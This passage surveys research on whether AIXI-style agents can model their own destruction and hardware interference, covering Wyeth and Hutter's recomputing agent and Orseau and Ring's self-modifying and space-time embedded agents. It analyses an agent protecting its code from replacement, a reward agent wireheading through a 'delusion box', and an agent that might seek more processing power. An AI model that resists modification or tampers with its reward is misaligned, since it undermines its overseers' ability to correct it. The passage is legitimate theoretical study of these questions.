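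Wyeth and Hutter examine a different approach, which treats the missing probability as ignorance and plans for the worst. They consider every way of distributing that probability among the possible futures, and value each policy by the distribution that is worst for it. This value is called a Choquet integral. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. They prove that every policy then has the same value whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or as ignorance. An AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 would therefore behave the same way under either interpretation.

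The two interpretations can lead to different behavior when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward in step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the end is death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the end only marks the limit of the agent's predictions, the worst it can expect afterwards is a reward of 1 in every step, because no lower reward exists. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

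An agent that plans for the worst also no longer prefers death in the earlier example with negative rewards. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst possible future is −1 at every step, which is worth −10 with the discount of 0.9. An agent whose life is worth −7 prefers living to that future.

The approach also has a technical advantage. If rewards are never negative and 0 is possible, a program can approximate AIXI's expected reward from below, with estimates that only rise. Under the death interpretation, this generally fails once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep" and grant that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An ignorant but hopeful agent might treat the same missing probability as a reason to take the risk.

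Their paper also generalizes AIXI to pursue goals other than reward. Under the death interpretation, the designers of such an agent have to assign a value to every history that breaks off, so they can decide how bad death is. Standard AIXI always assigns death a value of 0.

### How much of Bensinger's claim survives

If missing probability means death, Bensinger was wrong to say that AIXI has no way to consider its own death. He had also said that he would be refuted if AIXI developed a conception of death over time, but Martin and colleagues found that AIXI starts with some expectation of death and loses it by surviving. This supports his broader complaint that such an agent learns poorly from experience.

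If missing probability means ignorance, the stopping programs no longer count as beliefs about death, which strengthens his claim about AIXI's beliefs. His claim about its behavior is weaker, because a pessimistic AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 avoids an action after which it can predict nothing, just as it would avoid one it thought fatal.

Specialist #2's conjecture remains open in both papers. A proof that AIXI's estimated probability of death falls in the long run does not rule out a history in which the estimate comes close to 1 just before the anvil lands. The learning theorems also assume that the true environment is in AIXI's hypothesis class, but a universe that contains AIXI is outside that class.

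Even on the death interpretation, semimeasure loss represents only complete destruction. If an anvil damages the machine without destroying it, it keeps receiving percepts, so no probability is missing, but the machine may no longer carry out the actions that AIXI's formula selects.

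## Whether AIXI can learn that its hardware can be interfered with

The critics expect AIXI to misunderstand damage that leaves its robot running but changes what the robot does. Specialist #1 thought AIXI would understand such damage as well as any agent could.

### Damage as a new environment

The specialist imagines AIXI running on a chip in a robot with sensors, motors and a receiver for rewards. After step 718, a fault gives action 1 the effect of action 2, so the right arm stretches out instead of the left. AIXI still believes it took action 1, but sees the wrong arm move. A program can simulate a world whose rules change at step 718, so AIXI's hypothesis class has included the faulty setup from the start.

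If it takes 20 extra bits to describe the fault, this program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without the fault. AIXI can still learn quickly. The first time the wrong arm moves, AIXI discards every program that predicted with certainty that the left arm would move. That leaves the program with the fault and other explanations of the surprise, such as a single slip, which AIXI can test by trying action 1 again.

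The same reasoning applies to sensors. A camera mounted upside down changes the percepts by a computable rule, so some program in the class describes the change. If a fault follows no computable rule, AIXI cannot learn it, but the specialist points out that computable agents cannot either.

The specialist's argument works only if the tampering amounts to a computable transformation of the actions. Crossed wires between the chip and the arms meet this condition, but damage to memory may not. AIXI selects each action based on its complete history, so if a magnet erased that history, the robot would start learning again from nothing. A program that described the robot's behavior exactly would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do. The same problem arises if a fault changes the weights AIXI gives to its hypotheses. At best, a program could imitate such a robot by assigning probabilities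 to its next movement.

When wires are crossed, an intact chip observes a faulty arm, but damage to memory or beliefs also affects the part that would have to learn about the fault.

Soares made a related objection in an exchange of comments with Cyan. He accepted that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its computations, but thought it would not believe that changing the memory would change the computations.

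Cyan imagined a program that simulates the entire robot, including its computer. If a laser cuts the simulated computer in half, no signal can pass from the robot's sensors to its motors. But the program still sets the motor voltage to whatever action AIXI is considering, because that is how it uses its input. Cyan conceded this point to Soares, but later wondered whether they had both misread Hutter's formula.

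Specialist #1 argues that the class also contains a program that ignores AIXI's actions after the cut. The additional rule makes that program longer, so AIXI would need evidence to prefer it, and AIXI can get that evidence only from interference it survives.

### Two definitions of AIXI

When surgeons put electrodes into a brain, the patient's behavior changes, and we infer that thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether AIXI could make the same discovery because they used different definitions of its off-policy behavior, which is what it does after actions it would not have chosen.

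The usual definition leaves this open because it defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward from the start. In the earlier example with two buttons, AIXI presses left first, so an optimal policy needs a good response to each possible result of pressing left. It needs no particular response to a history that begins with right, because AIXI never presses right first. An electrode can still bring about such a history, and Wyeth and Hutter note that an optimal policy may technically ignore the AIXI formula after it.

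The plain version of AIXI takes its recorded actions as given, updates its beliefs on those actions and its percepts, and then chooses the best next action. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The watcher learns nothing from the friend's mistakes about whether the game can change a player's choices. Likewise, if an electrode causes AIXI to act badly, the plain version treats those actions as if someone else had chosen them, so it doesn't learn from them that its own choices can be interfered with.

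The other version recomputes what it would have done. Let $\pi$ be AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent works out its first action $a^*_1$, combines it with the first percept to work out the second action, and continues up to the present:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent remembers its percepts but ignores the record of its actual actions. Instead, it recomputes its past actions and acts as if it had taken the recomputed ones. It can still find out what it actually did if it can see its own body, because its movements appear in its percepts. Wyeth estimates that the recomputation multiplies the time an approximation needs to choose an action by roughly the number of steps so far.

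Wyeth suspects that people resemble the recomputing version. We see our hands move and hear ourselves speak, but these are percepts. It is much harder to say where the brain would store a record of the choices themselves, and he thinks we may reconstruct them when we look back. He admits this argument is far from rigorous.

### An electrode that reverses left and right

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it moves left and 0 whenever it moves right. A lamp shows when an electrode in the robot's chip is on. The electrode reverses the robot's choice, and the chip then records the reversed action.

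The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the robot always carries out the action, and under the second, it does the opposite while the lamp is on. The second takes 5 more bits to describe, so the weights are 0.97 and 0.03. Both versions of AIXI therefore start by choosing left.

| Step | Lamp | Plain version chooses | Robot moves | Reward | Recomputing version chooses | Robot moves | Reward |
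|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | left | left | 1 | left | left | 1 |
| 2 | on | left | right | 0 | left | right | 0 |
| 3 | off | left | left | 1 | left | left | 1 |
| 4 | on | left | right | 0 | right | left | 1 |
| 5 | on | left | right | 0 | right | left | 1 |
| 6 | off | left | left | 1 | left | left | 1 |
| Total | | | | 3 | | | 5 |

The versions diverge after step 2. The plain version finds "right" in its record and sees that the robot moved right. The first hypothesis predicts this, but the second predicts a move to the left, so the plain version discards the second, which is the only one that could have helped it. It keeps choosing left and would not give up any reward to have the electrode removed. More hypotheses would not help, because the robot's movements match the recorded actions. The plain version's mistake is to assume that its next choice will enter the record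 unchanged.

The recomputing version works out that it would have chosen left at step 2, but the camera shows a move to the right. It discards the first hypothesis and from then on chooses right whenever the lamp is on.

If the fault were in the wires between the chip and the wheels, the record would contain "left" and both versions would learn to compensate. Specialist #1 describes this case, since the specialist assumes AIXI still believes it took action 1. For interference inside the chip, the specialist's argument works only for the recomputing version.

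### Wyeth's theorem

Wyeth calls a difference between the chosen and the executed action action corruption. He represents it by a rule $f$, which gives the probability of each executed action $a'$, given the chosen action $a$ and what has happened so far. The rule can be applied in two places. It can alter the output of a policy $\pi$, which gives a corrupted policy $f\circ\pi$. Or it can be part of the environment $\mu$, which gives a new environment $\mu_f$:

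$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

In this environment, $f$ turns each chosen action into an executed one, and $\mu$ responds to the executed one. The sum covers every sequence of executed actions that could have occurred.

Wyeth proves that the recomputing version $\pi_{\text{off}}$, with its actions corrupted by $f$, has the same expected reward in $\mu$ as ordinary AIXI has in $\mu_f$:

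$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

The equation holds because the recomputing version's choices depend only on its percepts. Any sequence of percepts therefore determines the choices $a^*_1,a^*_2,\dots$ that led to it. On both sides of the equation, $f$ acts on these choices and $\mu$ responds to the result, so a given sequence of percepts has the same probability on both. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected rewards are equal. In the example, ordinary AIXI with the same two hypotheses would also collect 5 in a game where the lamp reverses the buttons.

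Wyeth interprets the theorem to mean that the recomputing version deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" here means only that it performs as well as AIXI would in $\mu_f$, and Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can do badly in a computable environment if its prior is bad. A version of the theorem also holds for every deterministic policy. For example, a robot that always chose left would collect 3 in both the electrode example and the game with reversed buttons. The theorem shows that corruption is equivalent to an ordinary feature of the environment, but the ability to learn about that feature has to come from AIXI's mixture.

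The theorem also resolves only part of the question about memory and beliefs. If an electrode disturbs the chip's reasoning for a few steps and the chip then recovers, $f$ can represent the disturbance as a run of wrong actions, provided they follow a computable rule. But the theorem applies only if the agent remembers its percepts correctly and recomputes its choices without error, so it doesn't cover a fault that falsifies the stored percepts or permanently alters the recomputation.

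### From electrodes to anvils

Wyeth infers that the recomputing version would probably avoid the anvil, given some help from its engineers. His argument assumes that somebody has built a very good approximation of AIXI, and it has four steps:

1. Before they give the robot powerful motors, the engineers let it learn about the outside world and tamper with its chip in ways that do no lasting harm.
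2. The agent notices that its movements sometimes differ from its recomputed choices, and that the differences follow the laws of physics. Programs of the form $\mu_f$ gain weight, where $\mu$ describes the world and $f$ describes how physical events disturb the chip. Once a program contains the physics, it needs few extra bits for $f$.
3. These programs predict that a falling anvil could corrupt the agent's actions permanently, perhaps leaving it with zero reward forever.
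4. The agent therefore strongly prefers not to drop the anvil.

To reach this conclusion, the agent only has to believe that damage to its chip stops its choices from taking effect, not that its choices depend on the chip.

The step from small disturbances to permanent corruption is informal. The theorem does not determine which programs have the most weight after the engineers' experiments. One program may derive the disturbances from physics and extend them to anvils, while another may contain a special rule for electrodes and predict that an anvil changes nothing. Wyeth expects the first kind to have more weight because it is simpler, but nobody has calculated the lengths of the programs. He assumes that any theory people can easily describe has a reasonable weight in AIXI's prior, and that AIXI will eventually adopt the theories that predict well.

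The agent does not need to be certain, however. Suppose it expects a total reward of 60 if it leaves the anvil alone, 62 if it drops the anvil harmlessly, and 0 if the anvil permanently corrupts its actions. It leaves the anvil alone if it gives permanent corruption a probability above about 3.2 percent. Bensinger's objection that AIXI has no evidence before the first fatal accident is also weaker here, because the engineers have supplied evidence from nonfatal accidents.

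### The hypothesis that AIXI is only a spectator

Learning about the chip could also lead AIXI to conclude that it is a passive observer. The chip's physics produces the robot's movements whether or not anyone interferes, so a program might predict them from physics alone and ignore AIXI's choices. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described this danger in *AIXI and Existential Despair*.

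Christiano imagines an agent in an indestructible box with one wire for input and one for output. In Model 1, the agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including that signal, and the agent's actions have no effect. Both models fit the data, but Model 1 must also specify how the actions control the wire, which Christiano supposes takes about 10,000 bits. Model 2 would then have almost all the weight.

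Under Model 2, all actions have the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Christiano fears that strange hypotheses would then determine what the agent does. His example is a world where the agent's output has no effect unless it is a certain string of 19 bits, which brings a large reward. The agent would try that string, then another, and behave erratically.

Wyeth replies, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, that AIXI gets its actions as free input, so a program that uses them to explain the robot's movements needs no bits to predict what AIXI will choose. This does not remove the bits that Christiano counts for specifying how the actions control the wire. Wyeth's post on the two definitions gives a better answer, that physics would predict the agent's choices poorly while the recomputing version predicts them with certainty. Suppose each action is a single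 bit that the agent can see on the wire, and Model 2 assigns probability 0.9 to each actual bit. Model 1 then makes up its disadvantage of 10,000 bits after about 66,000 steps. When someone tampers with the chip, the recomputed choices predict the wire less well, and the physical explanation becomes relatively more probable. Wyeth concludes that the agent believes it has free will exactly when it does.

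Christiano had considered a similar solution for approximations of AIXI, which could check only a few of Model 2's predictions, but thought it fragile. If the agent could observe the part of its hardware that directly controls the output wire, Model 2 could use that observation to predict the signal, and Model 1 would lose most of its advantage. Wyeth's training plan could have this effect if the engineers let the agent watch its own circuits closely. But his anvil argument doesn't require such detailed knowledge, just as a person can know that a hammer would ruin a radio without being able to predict what it will play next.

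Wyeth also argues that even if Model 2 kept most of the weight, it would cancel out of the decision, and the agent would act on the hypotheses under which its actions matter. A reader argued that the strange hypotheses would cancel too, because for every program that predicts a reward for some string, another of equal length predicts a loss. Christiano considered it extremely unlikely that they would all cancel, but neither side has a proof.

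### The limits Wyeth admits

Wyeth originally presented *responses to all criticisms of aixi* as a rebuttal of nearly every criticism, but now calls that "a drastic overstatement". He thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal. He does not claim that the recomputing version solves every problem an agent faces from being inside its world.

A real machine would compute only an approximation of $a^*$, which would improve with more computing power. Suppose a robot with a slow processor moves right, and after an upgrade it works out that it should have moved left. To the robot, this mismatch looks like one caused by an electrode. It might conclude that faster processors reduce corruption and start to seek them, which would give it the motive for self-improvement that Bensinger found missing from AIXI. Wyeth could not prove this, because the approximations may not converge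 stably.

A commenter on his post argued that an agent can predict fairly well what happens when it loses computing power, but cannot work out what a much smarter version of itself would achieve, especially if that version upgraded itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and considers it an open question whether the recomputing version could pursue more computing power. He accepts that the original AIXI does not cover self-improvement.

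The theorem also doesn't cover Soares's games, because Omega inspects the robot's hardware but never changes its actions. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur in practice. He compares them to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most patients could not produce that pattern at will, and could at most direct their attention to certain kinds of thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by letting an inner program choose some of the computations that an outer program runs. This might help a robot stay cool in the HeatingUp game, if the inner program itself did not produce too much heat.

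The recomputing version can learn about its place in the world only from interference that affects its performance. Wyeth suspects, but is unsure, that it could not work out that it is part of the universe merely by observing that computers exist. He knows of no case where this limitation would cause a practical failure. The agent also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. Wyeth does not know whether this would be a practical problem for AIXI or only a philosophical one.

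## Orseau and Ring's agents that the environment can change or compute

Wyeth's recomputing version keeps most of Hutter's theory, but Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had changed much more of it years earlier. In four papers from 2011 and 2012, they moved an AIXI-like agent's code into its environment, then its memory, and finally its whole computation. They started from Hutter's definitions and published at an artificial general intelligence conference where his theory was familiar. The first two papers won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. By the time Bensinger wrote his dialogue in 2014, researchers in AIXI's own tradition had already treated its separation from the world as a fault and tried to repair it.

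### The offer to become a simpleton

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) begins with an agent that can modify its own code. The environment cannot rewrite the code but can read it, so the agent's rewards can depend on which program it runs.

In Orseau and Ring's test case, the Simpleton Gambit, the agent can get a very high reward only by turning itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same action forever. Standard AIXI cannot represent this choice because its formula assumes that the agent will make every future decision by the same rule.

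The paper compares four kinds of agent, which all plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau's second paper of 2011, gives the full definitions, and the terms on which each agent should accept follow from them.

| Agent | What it counts as success | When it gains by becoming a simpleton |
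|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | The offer brings more reward than it expects otherwise |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal, preferably soon | The offer brings the goal closer |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | The offer makes its percepts easier to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | A simpleton would learn more than an active agent could |

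The reinforcement-learning agent, which includes AIXI as a special case, is the easiest to tempt because it is offered reward directly. The knowledge-seeking agent has the most to lose, since a program that repeats one action can't run experiments.

According to LessWrong's short wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, any utility-maximizing agent would accept the offer to become a simpleton, because nothing else it could do is worth as much, but an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer will do very badly. Suppose an agent has 100 cycles left and expects a total reward of 60 if it declines. As a simpleton, it would get 1 per cycle if the offer is real and nothing if it is not. It should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60 percent likely to be real. If the offer is fake, the agent cannot change back, because a simpleton makes no more decisions.

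### Code that the environment can overwrite

The second paper also lets the environment write to the agent's code. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the resulting code.

Ring and Orseau needed only a small change to AIXI's mathematics for this. Leaving out the weights for time, an AIXI-like agent values a history $h$ by the utility $u(h)$ it has just received plus the value of the best action it could take next:

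$$V(h)=u(h)+\max_{a}V(h,a)$$

The modifiable agent replaces the maximum with the action that its next code would select:

$$V(h,a)=\sum_{e,c}\rho(e,c\mid h,a)\,\big[u(h')+V(h',c(h'))\big]$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $c$ is the agent's code after that percept, and $h'$ is the history extended by both. This code selects the action $c(h')$. The agent's beliefs about the environment are represented by $\rho$, which has the same role as AIXI's universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter later traced AIXI's dualism to the assumption that nothing overwrites its policy, and this formula does not rely on that assumption.

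Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can earn 0.6 in each. In the first step, it could instead take a risky action that earns 0.7 but has a 10 percent chance of turning it into a simpleton that always presses a worthless button. An agent that assumes it will go on choosing well values the risky action at 0.7 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.1 and the safe one at 6.0, so it takes the risk. The modifiable agent values the risky action at 0.7 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.56, so it chooses the safe one. It protects its code because worse code would make worse choices, which is the reason Bensinger found missing from AIXI.

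Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step when the code is intact and 0 otherwise. Even this agent can become too cautious. In one environment, action 0 deletes its program for one step, and then the environment restores it. After enough of these losses, the agent never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even necessary for its survival. Ring and Orseau adapted this argument from Orseau's earlier proof that AIXI stops exploring in some environments.

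They then argue that a reinforcement-learning agent can behave exactly like the survival agent. This happens if the agent can use a device they call a delusion box to set its own reward signal to the maximum, and the only threat is replacement by a simpleton that sets the signal to 0. The agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so the best plan for getting reward is also the best plan for preserving the code. The same kind of agent that would give up its code for reward in the Simpleton Gambit protects it here, because it needs the code to keep getting reward.

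The argument covers a special case with only two possible programs and an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run. They call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they could not always give a full proof.

### Memories that the environment can forge

The theorem about Wyeth's recomputing version requires the agent to remember its percepts correctly. Orseau and Ring had already studied agents without this guarantee in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). They let the environment alter the agent's memory but not its code, and ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

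The agent can sometimes detect a false memory by working out what it would have done after each remembered percept and comparing the result with the remembered action. If they differ, the memory is false. Wyeth's agent makes much the same comparison but trusts its percepts and looks for interference with its actions.

The environment can alter the agent's memory and still pass this test if it also deletes the most recent cycles. Suppose it lets ten new cycles accumulate, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining percept, and repeats. After 1,000 cycles, the agent remembers about 500, and 100 percepts have been changed. The agent detects nothing because, at the time of each change, the altered percept comes after the last action it remembers, so every remembered action is still one it would have chosen.

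A reliable clock would expose the missing cycles, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can still fool a reinforcement-learning agent or a prediction-seeking agent infinitely often. In certain environments, these agents settle into behavior that a program can compute. The environment can then write a complete false past of the right length, including the actions the agent would have taken in it. One such environment alternates the agent's memory between a past in which every percept was 0 and one in which every percept was 1. Encrypting the memory is not a general solution, because the agent can do so only if the environment lets it write there.

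The knowledge-seeking agent seems to be safer. If a program could predict the agent's actions, the agent would leave some experiments permanently untried, so it could not distinguish two environments that differ only in the results of those experiments. That would contradict an earlier theorem of Orseau's about this agent, so a forger cannot keep inventing pasts that match the agent's behavior. Orseau and Ring themselves point out a gap in this argument, which is that a forger might transform the true record by some simple rule without predicting anything.

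Orseau and Ring prove that an agent whose memory can change may need to act at random. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the environment gives it the same memory in the second and third cycles. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed in the second cycle. Otherwise it gives 0 and restores the same memory. A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same memory, so it keeps pressing the same button and never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets a reward about half the time. AIXI is deterministic, so its intelligence would not help it here.

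An agent that knows its memory may be false has a further difficulty, which is that it doesn't know what time it is. Orseau and Ring first consider a passive observer with a memory $m$. They give each environment $q$ credit for every time step at which it would produce that memory:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_{q}w_q\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of the environment, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to one, with earlier steps counting for more. Suppose the $\gamma_t$ are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and two environments have equal prior weight. One always produces $m$, and the other produces it only at the third step. The first keeps all of its prior weight and the second keeps 1/8, so an observer that finds $m$ in its memory should give the first a probability of 8/9.

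Actions make this much harder. To evaluate an action, the agent must predict what it will do next. But its future self will not know its past either, so it will have to consider every earlier self that could have led to the memory it has then, and each of those selves had the same problem. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by averaging over all possible sequences of past actions, regardless of which policy would have produced them. They concede that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

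### Three steps to an agent inside the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also from 2012, Orseau and Ring combine the earlier changes and then remove the outside computer that still runs the agent. They do this in three steps.

The first is to limit the agent's resources. Legg's measure of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses, so AIXI, the agent it specifies, would compute forever and never act if someone built it. In 1995 Stuart Russell had proposed another measure, bounded optimality, which ranks programs by how well they do on a particular machine. In each cycle, the machine runs a program for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second, and takes a default action if the program has not produced one.

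Orseau and Ring apply Russell's limits to Legg's wide range of environments. A program $\pi_t$ may use $\tilde t$ steps of computation per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must also hold its own code. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program that will replace it in the next cycle. Its value after a history $h$ is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid e_{t-1})\sum_{e_t}\rho(e_t\mid h,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big]$$

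The first sum covers what the program may do, and the second covers how the environment may respond. No algorithm can find the best program in general. But the best program is an ordinary program that stays within its limits, whereas AIXItl takes about $2^l$ times as long to run as the programs it considers.

The second step puts the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, $\pi'$, and the environment determines the actual one, which may differ if a technician has installed an update or a cosmic ray has flipped a bit. Orseau and Ring notice that separate actions and percepts are no longer necessary, because the agent acts by writing in its own region of the environment and learns from what appears there. They call this a space-embedded agent. An outside computer still runs its code instantly, however long the calculation.

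An environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For every agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 in every cycle and gives any other agent 1. No reinforcement-learning agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Lattimore's BayesExp has roughly this kind of guarantee in the dualist setting, but the guarantee cannot hold when the environment contains the agent's code.

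In the third step the environment also computes the agent. The time limit disappears from the mathematics, because the agent gets as much computation as the physics of its world allows. Since the same process now determines what the agent does and what happens to it, Orseau and Ring merge the two sums into one:

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

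- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, including anything its designers put in its memory.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit the best initial program might be infinitely long. In practice, $\tilde l$ is the longest program that the designers are willing to write.
- $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's region at step $t$. After the first step it may be larger than $\tilde l$ bits.
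- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})$ is the probability of that state, given all the earlier ones. It has to cover the laws of physics, everything else in the world, and the agent's own computation.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of what has happened so far, between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights of all steps add up to one.
- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything that comes later, which the same formula defines.

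AIXI's formula has a $\max$ for every future action, while Orseau and Ring's has only one, over the initial program, and the environment determines everything after that. They believe their equation precisely represents what people trying to build an artificial general intelligence are aiming for.

The equation gives the right answer in Soares's games. If $\rho$ contains the rules of Botworld and $u$ is the score, the best initial program for the Precommitment game is one that shows Omega the registers it wants to see and then collects the \$100 cargo. In HeatingUp, the best program computes little enough to stay cool. The equation ranks programs by everything that running them causes, unlike Hutter's proof about AIXItl.

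### The agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change in steps by fixed rules. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent is a square of cells. With $\tilde l$ = 10,000 bits, the designers can set the initial state of a 100-by-100 square but have no control over the cells outside it.

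Some of the agent's cells form a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest.

Suppose only 100 steps count, each with weight 1/100. The designers think there is a 60 percent chance that the surroundings are empty and a 40 percent chance that a glider will arrive after 20 steps. They compare two squares.

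| Initial square | Heart lasts if surroundings are empty | Heart lasts if glider arrives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | 100 steps | 20 steps | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Heart with a mechanism that deflects gliders but wears out and crushes the heart after 90 steps | 90 steps | 90 steps | 0.90 |

They choose the second. If the square were large enough and the dangers more varied, the best pattern might have to observe its surroundings, learn from them and plan. The utility function is part of the designers' definition of success and need not appear in the pattern, so a pattern that protects its heart by reflex could score as well as one that has a concept of its heart.

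The example also gives death a plain meaning. When a glider hits the heart, the grid continues to change and the utility stays at 0. The hypothesis describes a world that goes on without the agent, as Bensinger wanted. AIXI can represent death only as the end of its percepts or as an unending series of zero rewards.

The designers can also value things other than the agent. Orseau and Ring let the region that the utility function examines extend to the entire grid, so the aim could be to maximize the total number of live cells. Bensinger's complaint that AIXI cares only about its input does not apply to an agent defined this way.

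The agent's boundary is harder to define. The heart and the cells that protect it may drift away from the original square, and after a few steps the grid may contain nothing that marks where the agent ends. Orseau and Ring therefore describe $\pi_t$ as a window onto the part of the environment that matters for utility. They leave open which part of the computation is the agent and what it means for that part to live or die.

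### What they said about dualism and choice

Orseau and Ring compare the usual framework to dualism in the philosophy of mind, and their own to physicalism, the view that everything is physical. They call the separation of agent and environment "quite successful as a working hypothesis" but say it can be problematic in the real world. An agent that does not recognize that something outside it might alter its computer or memory "may tend toward highly risky behaviors", which is a general form of the anvil problem.

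They also claim that a space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, such as an update that lets it use new sensors, and that AIXI and AIXItl cannot. They say the same limit applies to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. Outsiders could give it new code along with such a proof, but Orseau and Ring consider this only a restricted form of outside modification.

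AIXI could learn to predict what a scanner over its circuits would show after a technician's visit, but its formula cannot represent that the technician has changed the rule by which it will choose. The claim about AIXI is correct about this limitation, and Bensinger later reached the same conclusion in his argument about the scanner.

The equation also bears on free choice, because an environment that computes the agent also computes the agent's decisions. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice. They then qualify this, because the programmers are also part of the environment, and the world's initial conditions ultimately generate both them and their program.

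That thought raises the question of which environments are most likely to have produced a given string of bits that implements an intelligent agent. The question is close to the anthropic reasoning that Wyeth's agent seems unable to do. Orseau and Ring do not answer it, but they point out that nobody can ask it in the usual framework, where the agent exists from the first step. Bensinger's preferred agent, which considers what sort of universe would contain something like itself, would have to answer it.

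### The missing probabilities

Nobody can use the equation without $\rho$, and the equation gives no way to find it. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which they equate with the universe we live in. They suggest that designers start with a universal mixture like AIXI's and adjust it using everything they know about the real world. But Orseau and Ring give no method for the adjustment, and the mixture is uncomputable.

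The gap matters more here than in Hutter's theory. AIXI begins with a crude prior and improves its beliefs with every percept, but in the space-time equation the designers use $\rho$ only once, to select the initial program. If they are wrong about the world, the equation has no later step that corrects the error. The program may learn from experience, but how well it learns depends on the mistaken $\rho$ they used to select it. Leike and Hutter's result that a bad prior can ruin AIXI suggests that a bad $\rho$ could ruin the designers' choice of program too.

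Wyeth and Hutter raised a different objection in 2025, doubting that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Much of what Hutter and his students proved depends on fixed channels for actions and percepts, but the space-time equation has no such channels and no fixed boundary around the agent. Without assumptions about $\rho$, the equation implies little more than that designers should start the program with the best expected consequences. Orseau and Ring grant part of this, writing that their framework might be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI because it hides the cycle of action and observation and makes an agent's behavior harder to reason about.

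They also present it as an advantage that the equation does not require an agent to predict the results of its own computation. Such an agent would have to reason about itself, which can lead to regress or contradiction. The equation instead ranks all the initial programs and takes the best, which "may, or may not, deal with self reference". This works because the idealized designer who does the ranking is outside the agent's world and has unlimited time. The equation therefore removes the dualism from the agent but leaves a version of it in the designer's position.

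### How much this conceded

Orseau and Ring accepted most of the critics' argument before Bensinger set it out. They agreed that a real agent's choices depend on hardware that the world can change, that AIXI cannot represent this, and that the omission could make an agent reckless. They did not prove that AIXI would destroy itself. They kept Hutter's use of expected utility and the universal prior, and described AIXI as the first formal and sound definition of universal artificial intelligence. Hutter did not co-author any of the four papers, so the concession is theirs. His reported view that AIXI would leave the anvil alone is compatible with that concession only if training or experience can make up for the missing self-model.

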